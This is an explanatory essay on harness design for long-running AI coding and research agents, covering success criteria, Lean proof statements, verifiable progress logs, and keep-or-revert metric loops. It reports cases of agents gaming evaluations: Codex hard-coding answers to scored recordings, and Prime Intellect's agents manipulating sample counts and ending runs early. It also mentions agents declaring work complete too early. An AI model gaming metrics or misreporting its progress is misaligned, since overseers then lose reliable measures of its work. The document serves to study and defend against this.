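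Such checks can need expensive machines. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof without seeing it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard describes this in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

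### Whether the statement says what its author meant

Lean can establish that a proof matches its statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement is the right one. Buzzard gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Suppose an agent is told to prove in Lean that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The agent would work until its budget ran out.

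This kind of mistake prevents success, but a statement that is too weak can do more damage, because the agent can prove it and pass every check. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, according to Xena Project, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

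Reading a statement can be a large job. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in that theorem. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof gives some reassurance that a mistake didn't make the statement false, but much less that a mistake didn't make it too easy to prove.

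The Riemann proof was in a better position because its central statement uses Mathlib's definitions. The release also proves results about a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release supplies its own statements for these. Those statements need a separate reading, which the page provides clause by clause.

A formal proof can also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Such a mismatch leaves the Lean theorem intact, but the theorem can't serve as a check on the paper's reasoning. Checking the written proof is therefore a different success criterion from finding out whether the theorem is true.

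Bastounis and colleagues also show that faithfully resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. No program can therefore translate all mathematical prose faithfully, but a mathematician can still check a single statement. An owner can make this easier by keeping the statement short and using definitions others have already examined.

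### Who should write the criteria

The person who wants the work done is the natural choice to write its success criteria, but may not have the time or knowledge to write 200 of them. In Anthropic's harness, a model drafts the list. The owner can still read and approve it before the first coding session, when mistakes are easiest to fix. Once several sessions have built on a wrong entry, correcting it also means undoing their work.

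Prabaker and Wilson, who work at Anthropic, report that the initializer could write a list of hundreds of entries in advance, and that later sessions then had to carry out design decisions that had turned out to be wrong. In a newer Anthropic harness, the planning model describes the product only in broad terms, and a building agent and an evaluating agent negotiate the detailed tests before each stage.

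An owner who wants a fixed list can avoid some of the problem by describing results instead of methods. "The total is $45" remains a fair test however the agent stores discount codes. An entry that requires a particular database table commits the agent to a technical choice before anyone has tried it. The $45 entry is also better than "discount codes work", which leaves the agent to decide what working means.

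Mathematicians have developed a similar practice for AI proofs. In Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, each trusted statement is written once, and a problem counts as solved only if the tool comparator accepts the submission. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) recommends a template for ordinary projects in which one folder contains only theorem statements. Scripts automatically compare the proofs with that folder, on the author's computer and again whenever the shared repository changes. The folder gives a human reviewer a short set of files to read, but the owner still has to keep the agent from editing it.

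A person doesn't need to understand a proof to use this division of labour. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026), a self-described "math noob", describes a month of working with AI on a 50-year-old question about an unusual number system. The proof passed the mechanical checks, but Abramov couldn't judge alone whether the theorem was the one Conway had in mind, so a few people who knew both Lean and the field read the statement and said it looked right.

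### Changing a criterion during the work

Some criteria will be wrong. The shop's list might say that 10% off a $50 order makes $40, or two entries might disagree about whether the same total includes sales tax. The prompt in Anthropic's harness forbids the agent from removing or editing tests, and the post doesn't describe what to do when a test is wrong. The stricter loop shown earlier would keep returning to an impossible feature until the budget ran out.

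The agent therefore needs a way to object without being able to act on the objection. Formal proof offers an unusually clear way, because the agent can prove that the target is false. AXLE has a setting that accepts a proof of the statement's negation. An agent given Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem could submit the counterexample with zeros, and the checker would confirm that the original task was impossible. The owner could then add the missing condition that the numbers be positive.

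Some challenges ask the agent for an answer, such as the largest number with a certain property, as well as a proof. AXLE lets the agent refute such a challenge only by proving that every possible answer fails. Otherwise, the agent could avoid a hard problem by proposing a bad answer and refuting it.

Objections in software are rarely this conclusive, but the agent can still submit evidence. For the tax conflict, it could show that the two entries require different totals for the same basket. For the $40 total, it could point to the 10% discount in the description. The harness would mark the entry as disputed and move on to another feature. A disputed entry should still count as unfinished. Otherwise, the agent could improve its score by disputing whatever it found difficult.

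Human projects already have rules like this for removing tests. OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, has a shared test suite called Tempest. The *Tempest Test Removal Procedure* requires anyone proposing to remove a test to link to its new location in another test suite and to look up its record in a database of test results, which the proposer can read but not change. A test also can't be removed if an outside user of Tempest depends on it. Proposers have to justify a removal with facts that other people can check, so they can't remove a test just because it is inconvenient.

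The owner should make any approved change to the criteria between sessions and record the reason with it. The evaluator then has to run the revised check on the current code, even if the code passed the old one. If the owner raises the discount from 10% to 15%, a pass under the old rule doesn't show that the code meets the new one. Keeping earlier versions of the feature list also lets the owner see whether a late rise in completed features came from better code or easier criteria.

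This procedure delays work when nobody is available to decide. In an overnight run, a disputed entry may wait until morning, and until then the agent can work only on features that don't depend on it. If the dispute concerns how the shop calculates every total, there may be little left to do, and the harness should stop the run instead of letting the agent choose a new rule and build on it.

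## Recording progress that the next session can verify

When a run resumes after an overnight pause, the new session has only the shop's code, the feature list and whatever records the earlier sessions left. Some of these records are measurements and others are the previous agent's opinion of its own work, but the two can look the same in a folder of text files.

### Four kinds of record

The agent's notes are often the only record of why it made a decision. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes agents at Anthropic that kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks when they got stuck on a bug. This record can save a later session hours of repeated work. But notes also preserve the agent's mistakes, so if they list the code that calculates sales tax as finished, for example, the next session should still run its tests.

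Notes also go out of date. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that engineers at the coding company Cursor told agents to rewrite their scratchpad often instead of adding to it. Cursor's harness separately logged every agent message, system action and command output with a timestamp, so engineers could replay a session. An agent could then work from a short, current file, and the full history remained available if the file was wrong.

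Version history is better evidence of what the code was than the agent's notes. Git stores a snapshot of the project at each commit and calculates the commit's ID from the snapshot, the message and the previous commit's ID, so altering an old commit changes the ID of every later one. An agent can rewrite the history in its own copy, but an owner who has saved the latest ID elsewhere can detect this. The commit message deserves no more trust than the notes, since the agent wrote both. The author's name is also unverified, because Git takes it from the settings on that machine.

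A test result applies to one version of the code and one version of the tests. "All tests pass" in a progress file leaves out both, and the agent may have run three tests out of 300. The next session can rely on the result much more if the harness ran the tests and recorded the commit ID, the command, the number of tests and each failure message.

The harness can keep these results in an append-only log, like the session log in Anthropic's Managed Agents. The log should be stored outside the agent's container so that the agent can't change old entries. An agent that can add entries could still record a pass for tests it never ran, so the harness should write the test results itself and label anything that came from the agent.

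### How a status field can lose a failure

Suppose the shop's harness keeps a status file with one field per feature and overwrites the field after each test. At the end of the fifth session, the file contains this:

```json
{ "sales_tax": "pass" }
```

An append-only log of the same session would contain more:

```text
01:12  commit 7c1e  sales_tax  pass
01:47  commit e90b  sales_tax  FAIL  expected 4.13, got 4.12
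01:49  commit e90b  sales_tax  pass
```

Suppose a test fails, and the agent runs it again two minutes later and it passes. Both runs used commit `e90b`, so nobody had fixed the code in between. The new discount code changes a rounding setting that the tax code also uses. The tax on a $50 order at 8.25% is $4.125, which should round up to $4.13, but the shop charges $4.12 if a discount calculation runs first.

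A session that reads only the status file will start the next feature and leave the bug in place. A session that also reads the log can see that the result changed while the code stayed the same, and look for the cause. The harness could also count a feature as passing only if every run at the current commit passed.

Logs can also lose entries by accident. Carlini's published loop script writes each session's output to a file named after the current commit, replacing any existing file with that name. If a session ends without committing anything and the next one starts from the same commit, the second log overwrites the first. The owner then loses the log of a session that made no progress, which may be the one most worth reading. Adding the start time to the file name would prevent this.

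### A start-up routine

In Anthropic's two-agent harness, the coding agent reads the records and tries out the application before it builds anything. A more careful version has the harness do the checking:

1. The agent reads the notes, the recent commits, the feature list and any rejections from the evaluator.
2. The harness copies the latest commit into a new container and builds it there. If last night's build worked only because of a file the agent never committed, this one will fail.
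3. The harness runs the existing tests before the agent changes anything. Without this step, the agent can't distinguish a regression it causes from one it inherited.
4. The harness compares the results with the notes and the log. If the notes list sales tax as finished but its test fails, the other claims from that session need checking too.
5. If everything passes, the agent starts the next feature. Otherwise, it repairs the fault or returns to the last good version.

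The last good version is the newest commit that built successfully and passed every test, according to the log. Returning to it is quick but removes any sound work done since. A single failure with a clear message is usually worth trying to repair before going back. If the project no longer builds, or one attempt at a repair has already failed, going back may take less work. The harness can keep the abandoned commits on a separate branch so that a later session can recover the good parts.

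On a large project, these checks take time and produce a lot of text. Carlini found that Claude couldn't tell the time and would spend hours running tests if left alone, so the test program had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could recognise its own regressions. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the files. A single agent that always used the fast option would leave most tests unrun, so the harness would still have to run them all before recording a commit as good.

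Carlini also had the tests print at most a few lines and write the details to a file, to keep the context window from filling up. Each error went on one line with its reason, so that an agent could find it with a text search.

### Summarising a session or starting afresh

The same records affect whether the harness should compact the conversation or start a new session when the context window fills up.

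A summary can carry over reasoning that the agent hasn't written down anywhere else, for example that it has ruled out two causes of the rounding bug and was about to test a third. But if the agent wrongly concluded that the tax code was fine, the summary will probably repeat that too. A new session loses the unwritten reasoning and builds its picture of the shop from code and test results, which a program can check, but this takes time. Carlini's agents started each session in a fresh container and spent significant time getting oriented, especially on large projects.

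Cursor used both methods. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a system that started afresh after each cycle of work. Lin wrote that periodic fresh starts were still necessary to combat "drift and tunnel vision". A later version had agents summarise automatically at the context limit and reminded them of their goal in the system prompt. Its lead agent stopped running agents at random and declared the work complete too early. Lin blames these problems on giving one agent too many roles.

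In Cursor's final design, planning agents ran for long periods and created tasks. Each worker took one task, worked on its own copy of the code and finished with a handoff to its planner that included any concerns and departures from the plan. Cursor changed roles, prompts and memory together, so its experience doesn't show the effect of summarising alone. The model matters too, since Anthropic's engineer needed context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not for Opus 4.5. A sensible compromise for the shop would be to summarise in the middle of a feature and start a new session once the feature has passed its tests, since by then the files hold most of what the next session needs.

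### Anthropic's C compiler

In a project published in February 2026, Carlini used 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agents had no internet access and no lead agent. Each had its own container and its own copy of a shared git repository, and a script similar to the Ralph loop started a new session whenever one ended. The agents could still affect part of the harness, since one accidentally killed its own loop.

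To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed the result to the shared repository and deleted the claim file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Claude could resolve them. A claim file shows only that an agent has started a task, and deleting it doesn't prove that the work succeeded. The agents relied on tests to check the work, and Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

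#### Using GCC as the reference

At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it is one huge task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this by comparing Claude's compiler with GCC, an established one. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the program could recompile some of that share with GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

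GCC served as a reference that the agents hadn't written, but few projects have one. The shop's owner could check an agent's rewrite of the checkout program against the old version, except for discount codes, which the old version never had.

#### Regressions, cost and limits

Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini added continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change, and enforced it more strictly to stop new commits from breaking working code. Carlini also tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults but only partly succeeded, because fixes and new features kept breaking other things.

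The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

It isn't a replacement for GCC. It fails on some projects, and the programs it compiles run less efficiently than GCC's do even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Its assembler and linker, which produce the final program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. On x86 processors, the kernel needs a small piece of start-up code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's version was over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. A test that checked only whether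 Linux started would have missed this dependence on GCC, but a reader can detect it by removing GCC from the machine and running the test again.

The developer and blogger Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

### Cursor's browser and whether it built

In January 2026, Cursor's engineers tried a larger experiment, in which agents worked on a web browser called FastRender for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. (SpaceX has since renamed Cursor to Grok Build, according to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.) Lin wrote in his announcement that hundreds of workers had pushed to the same branch with few conflicts. Cursor's chief executive posted that the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman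 (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

The engineers had first let agents of equal rank claim tasks through a single shared file. Agents failed to release their locks on the file or changed it without holding a lock, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. The agents also avoided hard tasks. Carlini's 16 agents had a separate file for each claim, which may partly explain why locking worked better there.

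#### The dispute

Two days after the announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 compiler errors. The blogger also wrote in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that recent CI runs had failed and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had published the code and a video of the browser, but no build instructions and no commit it vouched for.

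Posting as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, Lin acknowledged "some build errors", said they were now resolved, and explained that the failing CI test wasn't a standard check. A commenter asked whether an agent or a person had made the repairs. Others found a commit that involved Cursor's agent, but the history also contained several user names, so this didn't settle the question.

Cursor later explained that it had accepted some errors on purpose. When its engineers required every commit to be fully correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. With looser rules, the agents made up to 1,000 commits an hour. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said the errors stayed at a "stable rate" because agents fixed them within a few commits. In a written account, Lin suggests a separate "green"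 branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and repairs it before release.

Cursor added build instructions within days of the announcement. Willison (2026) followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window, as he describes in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon. Willison's own site was readable but showed the same closing quotation mark several times.

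The version that embedding-shapes tried didn't compile, but a later one did. Willison ran his test after the repairs, so it doesn't show that the agents had left the project in working order. The 100 failed commits are also a narrow sample, because at the system's peak rate agents would have made that many in about six minutes. But a long run needs at least one version that its owner can return to, and Cursor hadn't identified one.

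#### What a reader can check

The critic proposed that a browser should, at minimum, compile with a supported set of tools and display a trivial HTML page. Anyone can test this by copying a named commit, following the build instructions and opening such a page. Repeating the build on commits from across the week would show how often the project compiled and whether the errors stayed steady, as Lin said they did, but not whether a person had helped.

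Readers can check the separate claim that agents built the browser "from scratch" against the list of outside libraries. R&D World reports that the code used Mozilla's Servo engine, a layout library called Taffy and an optional JavaScript engine. Lin agreed that agents should have written some of these parts themselves, and said the instructions hadn't covered this. He denied that the agents had merely connected existing libraries, saying they were also developing the page-drawing system and other major parts. One agent had switched JavaScript off because the browser's own JavaScript engine wasn't ready.

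The critic then used a single agent to build a small browser in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 1.6 million in FastRender, and used no outside Rust libraries. Willison ran this browser too, as he describes in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026). The number of lines an agent writes is therefore a poor measure of its progress.

By July, Cursor was using a stronger test. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, wrote that the browser had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". Cursor's agents next rebuilt the database SQLite from its documentation alone, and the engineers scored the result on tests withheld from the agents. The new system, using Grok 4.5, passed 80% of them in four hours. The older system, using the same model, had so much trouble that the engineers paused it before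 the second hour.

Of the two early projects, the compiler can build Linux, and Willison could browse with FastRender. Gorman (2026) therefore goes too far in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* by describing them as "a web browser and a C compiler that didn't work". But a large experiment supports Gorman's argument that agents fail at a task without noticing and then build on the failure.

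### Twenty requests without a verdict

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 coding requests. The chains came from the histories of 140 real Python projects, so each request was for a change that human developers had made. The agent received each request in a new conversation and started from the code it had left after the previous one. When it submitted its work, a grader in a separate container ran hidden tests. The agent never learned whether it had passed, and the next request followed either way.

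Cuadron and Gupta use "silent miss" to mean a submission that fails its own hidden tests. The table gives the share of requests that each model missed in its first attempt at every chain. The other columns are averages over eight attempts.

| Model | Requests missed | Chains with a regression | Chains correct at the end | Chains with no miss or regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.0% | 22.9% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
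| Claude Opus 5 | 19.2% | 28.1% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.8% | 35.1% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26.8% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 27.0% | 30.1% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.1% | 30.1% | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 25.8% | 37.8% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28.2% | 42.2% | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.2% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | 42.4% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

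Even the best model broke previously working behaviour in more than a fifth of its chains. For nearly every model, the most common cause of failure was damage to behaviour that the request hadn't asked it to change. Agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes without knowing about them, so more chains were correct at the end than were correct throughout. But only 14–33% of the tests that failed later passed.

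#### The effect of building on a mistake

A missed request also made the next one harder. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of requests when nothing they built on was broken, and on 61% when three or more earlier requests were still failing. Part of this gap exists because difficult requests tend to come together. To control for that, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the human developers' code, where the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower than on code with an undetected mistake.

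When all the earlier requests had passed the hidden tests, models built on their own code almost as well as on the developers', with an average difference of one point. This supports checking the project before starting new work, as in the start-up routine above. However, the agents had usually submitted their work after their own tests passed, and those tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. If the routine reruns only tests like these, it can fail to detect a broken project.

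Asking another model to review the code didn't solve the problem either. Across all ten models, reviewers judged implementations correctly 53% of the time. Lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the faulty code, and strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

#### What a single message changed

In a further experiment, agents whose code failed a check received the message "verification failed" and had one chance to repair it. They fixed 28–60% of the newly failing tests, compared with 8–30% when they went straight on to the next request. If the repair succeeded, agents did as well on the next request as they did on code that had never been wrong. Starting a fresh session on the same code without the message didn't help. A fresh session may remove a misleading conversation, but the agent still needs evidence that the code is broken.

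When agents got this message after every miss, the average share of correct chains rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain and raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points. For the two models tested on this, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare message for three rounds. The harness should therefore record which test failed and how, as in the sales tax log, and show that entry to the next session.

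False alarms did little harm when they were rare. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected some correct submissions at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the code working. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit.

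## Keeping or reverting changes by one fixed metric

A test of the shop's sales tax passes or fails, so the harness can check when that feature works. Some jobs, such as making the checkout page load faster, have no such end point. For these, the harness measures the load time in milliseconds after each change and compares it with the old version's. The simplest complete design keeps the change if the number improves and undoes it if not.

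Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published a small example called *autoresearch* in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). It gives an agent a working program that trains a small language model and lets the agent experiment on that program overnight.

### Three files and a five-minute limit

The project has three files that matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads the text, builds the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and contains the evaluation function. Nobody edits it during a run.
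- `train.py` contains the model and its training loop, in about 630 lines. It is the only file the agent may edit, and the agent may change anything in it.
- `program.md` contains the instructions, which the human writes and revises.

The instructions describe a loop like this:

```text
best = score of the original train.py

repeat until the owner stops the run:
    edit train.py to try one idea
    train the model for 5 minutes
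    score = validation bits per byte
    if the run crashed:
        try a few fixes, then give up on the idea
    if score < best:
        commit the change
        best = score
    else:
        reset train.py to the last commit
```

Five minutes of training per idea allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night, on a single GPU (the type of chip that trains these models). A large, slow model and a small, fast one get the same time, so the agent can compare them directly. Karpathy acknowledges the drawback that the results depend on the hardware. A faster chip gets through more training in five minutes, so a different model may perform best on it.

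Testing one idea at a time makes it clear which edit changed the score, but it slows progress. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a similar loop that follows this rule because earlier, less structured attempts had failed.

### What bits per byte measures

Validation text is text that the model doesn't train on. At each point in it, the trained model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The evaluation function adds up the model's surprise at every token and divides by the length of the text:

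```text
bits per byte = (sum of -ln p over all tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)
```

Dividing by ln 2 converts the total from natural-logarithm units to bits. Lower values are better. At 1 bit per byte, the model's predictions could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size.

Counting bytes instead of tokens allows fair comparisons between models that split text differently. For example, if one model has an average loss of 2.8 nats per token with 4-byte tokens on average, and another has a loss of 3.4 with 5-byte tokens, the second has a higher loss per token because each token covers more text. Its loss per byte is still lower, at 0.98 bits against 1.01. Within one autoresearch run the tokenizer normally stays the same, so a fair comparison between designs depends mostly on using the same validation text and the same five-minute time limit.

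### What Karpathy's agents found

In one early run, the agent tried 83 experiments and kept 15 changes (Garry's List, *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*). The changes included a smaller batch (the amount of text the model processes between updates), different learning rates and a slightly deeper model. Karpathy then left an agent running for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

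Karpathy's records support the last figure. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long his small-model project takes to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 evaluations. On March 9, the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a cut of 10.9%. All the improvements in that update came from a private version of autoresearch, which had found them on a 12-layer model. They also worked on a 24-layer one. Karpathy trained the final version five times, and its average score was 0.2690, above GPT-2's 0.2565.

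### How fixed the setup is

The evaluation function is in `prepare.py`, which the agent may not edit. But `train.py`, which the agent may edit freely, stops training when the time runs out, calls the evaluation function and prints the score. The agent can therefore change any of these steps without touching `prepare.py`. A stricter design would have the harness do them.

The agent can also access the other two files. Karpathy suggests that users "disable all permissions", presumably meaning the approval prompts, since nobody will answer them overnight. File permissions could protect `prepare.py`, but they wouldn't help with the two jobs in `train.py`. *karpathy/autoresearch* (2026), a set of notes on the code, concludes that the prompt is a sufficient harness, at least for this task and with Claude. That may well be true of the runs so far, but the whole setup then depends on the agent following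 instructions.

In a stricter version, the harness itself would start the training, stop it after five minutes, score the saved model in a separate process and then commit or reset the code. The evaluator would still have to run model code that the agent wrote, so it should calculate the score from the model's predictions and check that each prediction uses only earlier text. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop in which the evaluator controls the measurements and the agents only read them. The loop improved all three training recipes it started from, so this kind of search can work with outside measurement.

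### Gaming in keep-or-revert loops

Agents can still game a metric even when they can't change the evaluator. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used the loop on a real product that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The agents had to write a program that identifies the verses in a noisy transcript and splits it by verse. They could read the scoring program but not change it. Claude Code (Opus 4.8) and Codex (GPT-5.5) each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments.

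The score adds three kinds of error, so lower is better, and an empty program gets 2.0. Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007. But both agents had invented the same general method, and Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, around the point where Claude stopped. Much of Codex's later gain came from storing the answers to individual recordings. Its three final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, compared with none in Claude's. The count could include a few legitimate constants, but one of Codex's programs matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer.

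The instructions didn't forbid this, and the harness made it easy. It scored the programs on the same recordings the agents used to improve them, and its failure reports included the correct answers.

For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues held back 107 of the 258 recordings, removed the answers from the failure reports and told both agents about the held-out data. They also gave each run a fresh copy of the project, because one agent had read another run's work through their shared git history. All three Codex runs no longer contained stored answers. The study can't show how much each of the four changes helped, because they were made together. Three runs per agent are also too few to establish a lasting difference between the products.

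Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes other kinds of gaming in the AI company's early loops for speeding up model training. Agents manipulated the number of samples to pass a statistical test and ended runs much earlier than they should have. The company's engineers then fixed the number of runs and the random seeds, which determine each run's random choices, and froze the program that accepts a record. After that, a separate model audited every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

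### The luckiest of 100 useless changes

An honest agent can also produce a misleading result, because training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. The starting weights are random, and GPUs don't always do arithmetic in the same order. In March, Karpathy trained one version of nanochat seven times with an identical command. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and only four of the seven runs beat GPT-2. Validation bits per byte is less noisy than that score, according to nanochat's notes, but it still varies.

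*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of Karpathy's loop to an unambiguous signal, which is whether the validation loss decreased. The measured change in loss is unambiguous, but it is harder to tell whether the model improved, especially when the loop tries many changes.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. About one of the 100 will look at least 2.3*s* better than the baseline, and the best will look 2.5*s* better on average. This average rises slowly with the number of changes tried, from 1.5*s* for 10 to about 3.1*s* for 700.

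The loop would keep about four of these useless changes. The first change has a one-in-two chance of scoring lower than the baseline, since either score is equally likely to be the lower. The second change has a one-in-three chance of scoring the lowest so far, the third has a one-in-four chance, and so on. Adding 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 gives about 4.2.

The same calculation gives about four for Karpathy's run of 83 experiments. He kept 15 changes, so luck is a poor explanation for the run as a whole, but we can't tell from the scores alone which changes were lucky. Garry's List goes too far when it says that every kept change helped and that the agent was right to discard the rest. One of the kept changes was a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training. Karpathy later noted that its benefit hadn't reproduced in another session. The original gain may have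 been luck, or the warm-up may have stopped helping once other settings had changed.

#### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a model's true score is 1.000 bits per byte, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002. After 100 useless changes, the best recorded score will be around 0.995, so the log will show a 0.5% improvement that doesn't exist.

The next change now has to beat that lucky score of 0.995. Suppose it is a good one that lowers the true score to 0.997. Noise will push its measured score below 0.995 only about one time in six, so the loop will probably revert it, even though it kept the earlier, useless change.

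### Repeat runs and unseen data

The first remedy is to measure the current best again. New measurements of the lucky version will average 1.000, which removes the false record. The new average should exclude the original score, because the loop selected that version for its good score.

Remeasuring isn't enough, because even when the score to beat is correct, half of all useless changes will beat it on a single run. The owner also needs to require a minimum improvement, repeat the promising experiments, or both. The table compares four rules using the numbers from the example. The last three assume that the owner has measured the current best often enough to know its true score.

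| Rule for keeping a change | Useless changes kept per 100 | Chance of keeping a real gain of 0.003 | Training time per 100 useless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run beats the recorded best | 4 | 16%, once the record is 0.995 | 8 hours |
| One run is better by 0.004 | 2 | 31% | 8 hours |
| One run is better by 0.002, then four new runs average 0.002 better | 0.4 | 58% | 14 hours |
| Eight runs average 0.002 better | 0.2 | 92% | 67 hours |

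Requiring a strict margin on a single run needs no extra runs but misses most small gains. Running every change eight times finds nearly all of them but takes almost three days. The third rule is a reasonable compromise for an overnight job because it repeats only the changes that look promising. Remeasuring the current best eight times adds another 40 minutes whenever the loop accepts a change.

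For Prime Intellect's official records, agents try to train a small model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. A claim succeeds only if the average loss over eight runs on fixed seeds is below 3.27859. A recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 should pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Repeated attempts weaken this protection, because if an agent submitted 100 such recipes, there would be roughly a 10% chance that at least one passed.

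The agents could choose their own methods for the smaller experiments before making a claim. Stronger agents tested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when the odds justified the extra runs. Weaker agents dropped whole families of ideas after one bad run. In 42 of roughly 100 runs, the agent found that rerunning the same recipe on the same seed changed the loss much less than switching seeds did. Comparing two recipes on a shared seed therefore removes much of the noise without extra training.

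#### What repeat runs can't correct

Repeating an experiment can't reveal whether a change helps only on the particular text or recordings in the evaluation. Autoresearch uses the same validation text for every decision and every repeated run. The owner needs a final set of data that neither the agent nor the loop has used.

The second Quran study shows how large the difference can be. One Codex program had an error of 0.0075 on the recordings it had worked with and 0.087 on the held-out ones. The extra tuning was mostly wasted, but it did no obvious harm. Codex's programs still had less error than Claude's at identifying and splitting verses in the held-out recordings, at 0.085 against 0.121. After the first study, Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's solution not to carry over to new data.

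Held-out data has the drawback that the agent can't learn from it, and there can also be too little of it. Only two of the held-out recordings contained something other than Quran recitation, so one mistake on them added 0.5 to a program's score. One Codex program made that mistake and scored 0.588 overall, although it was about as good as the other two at the main task.

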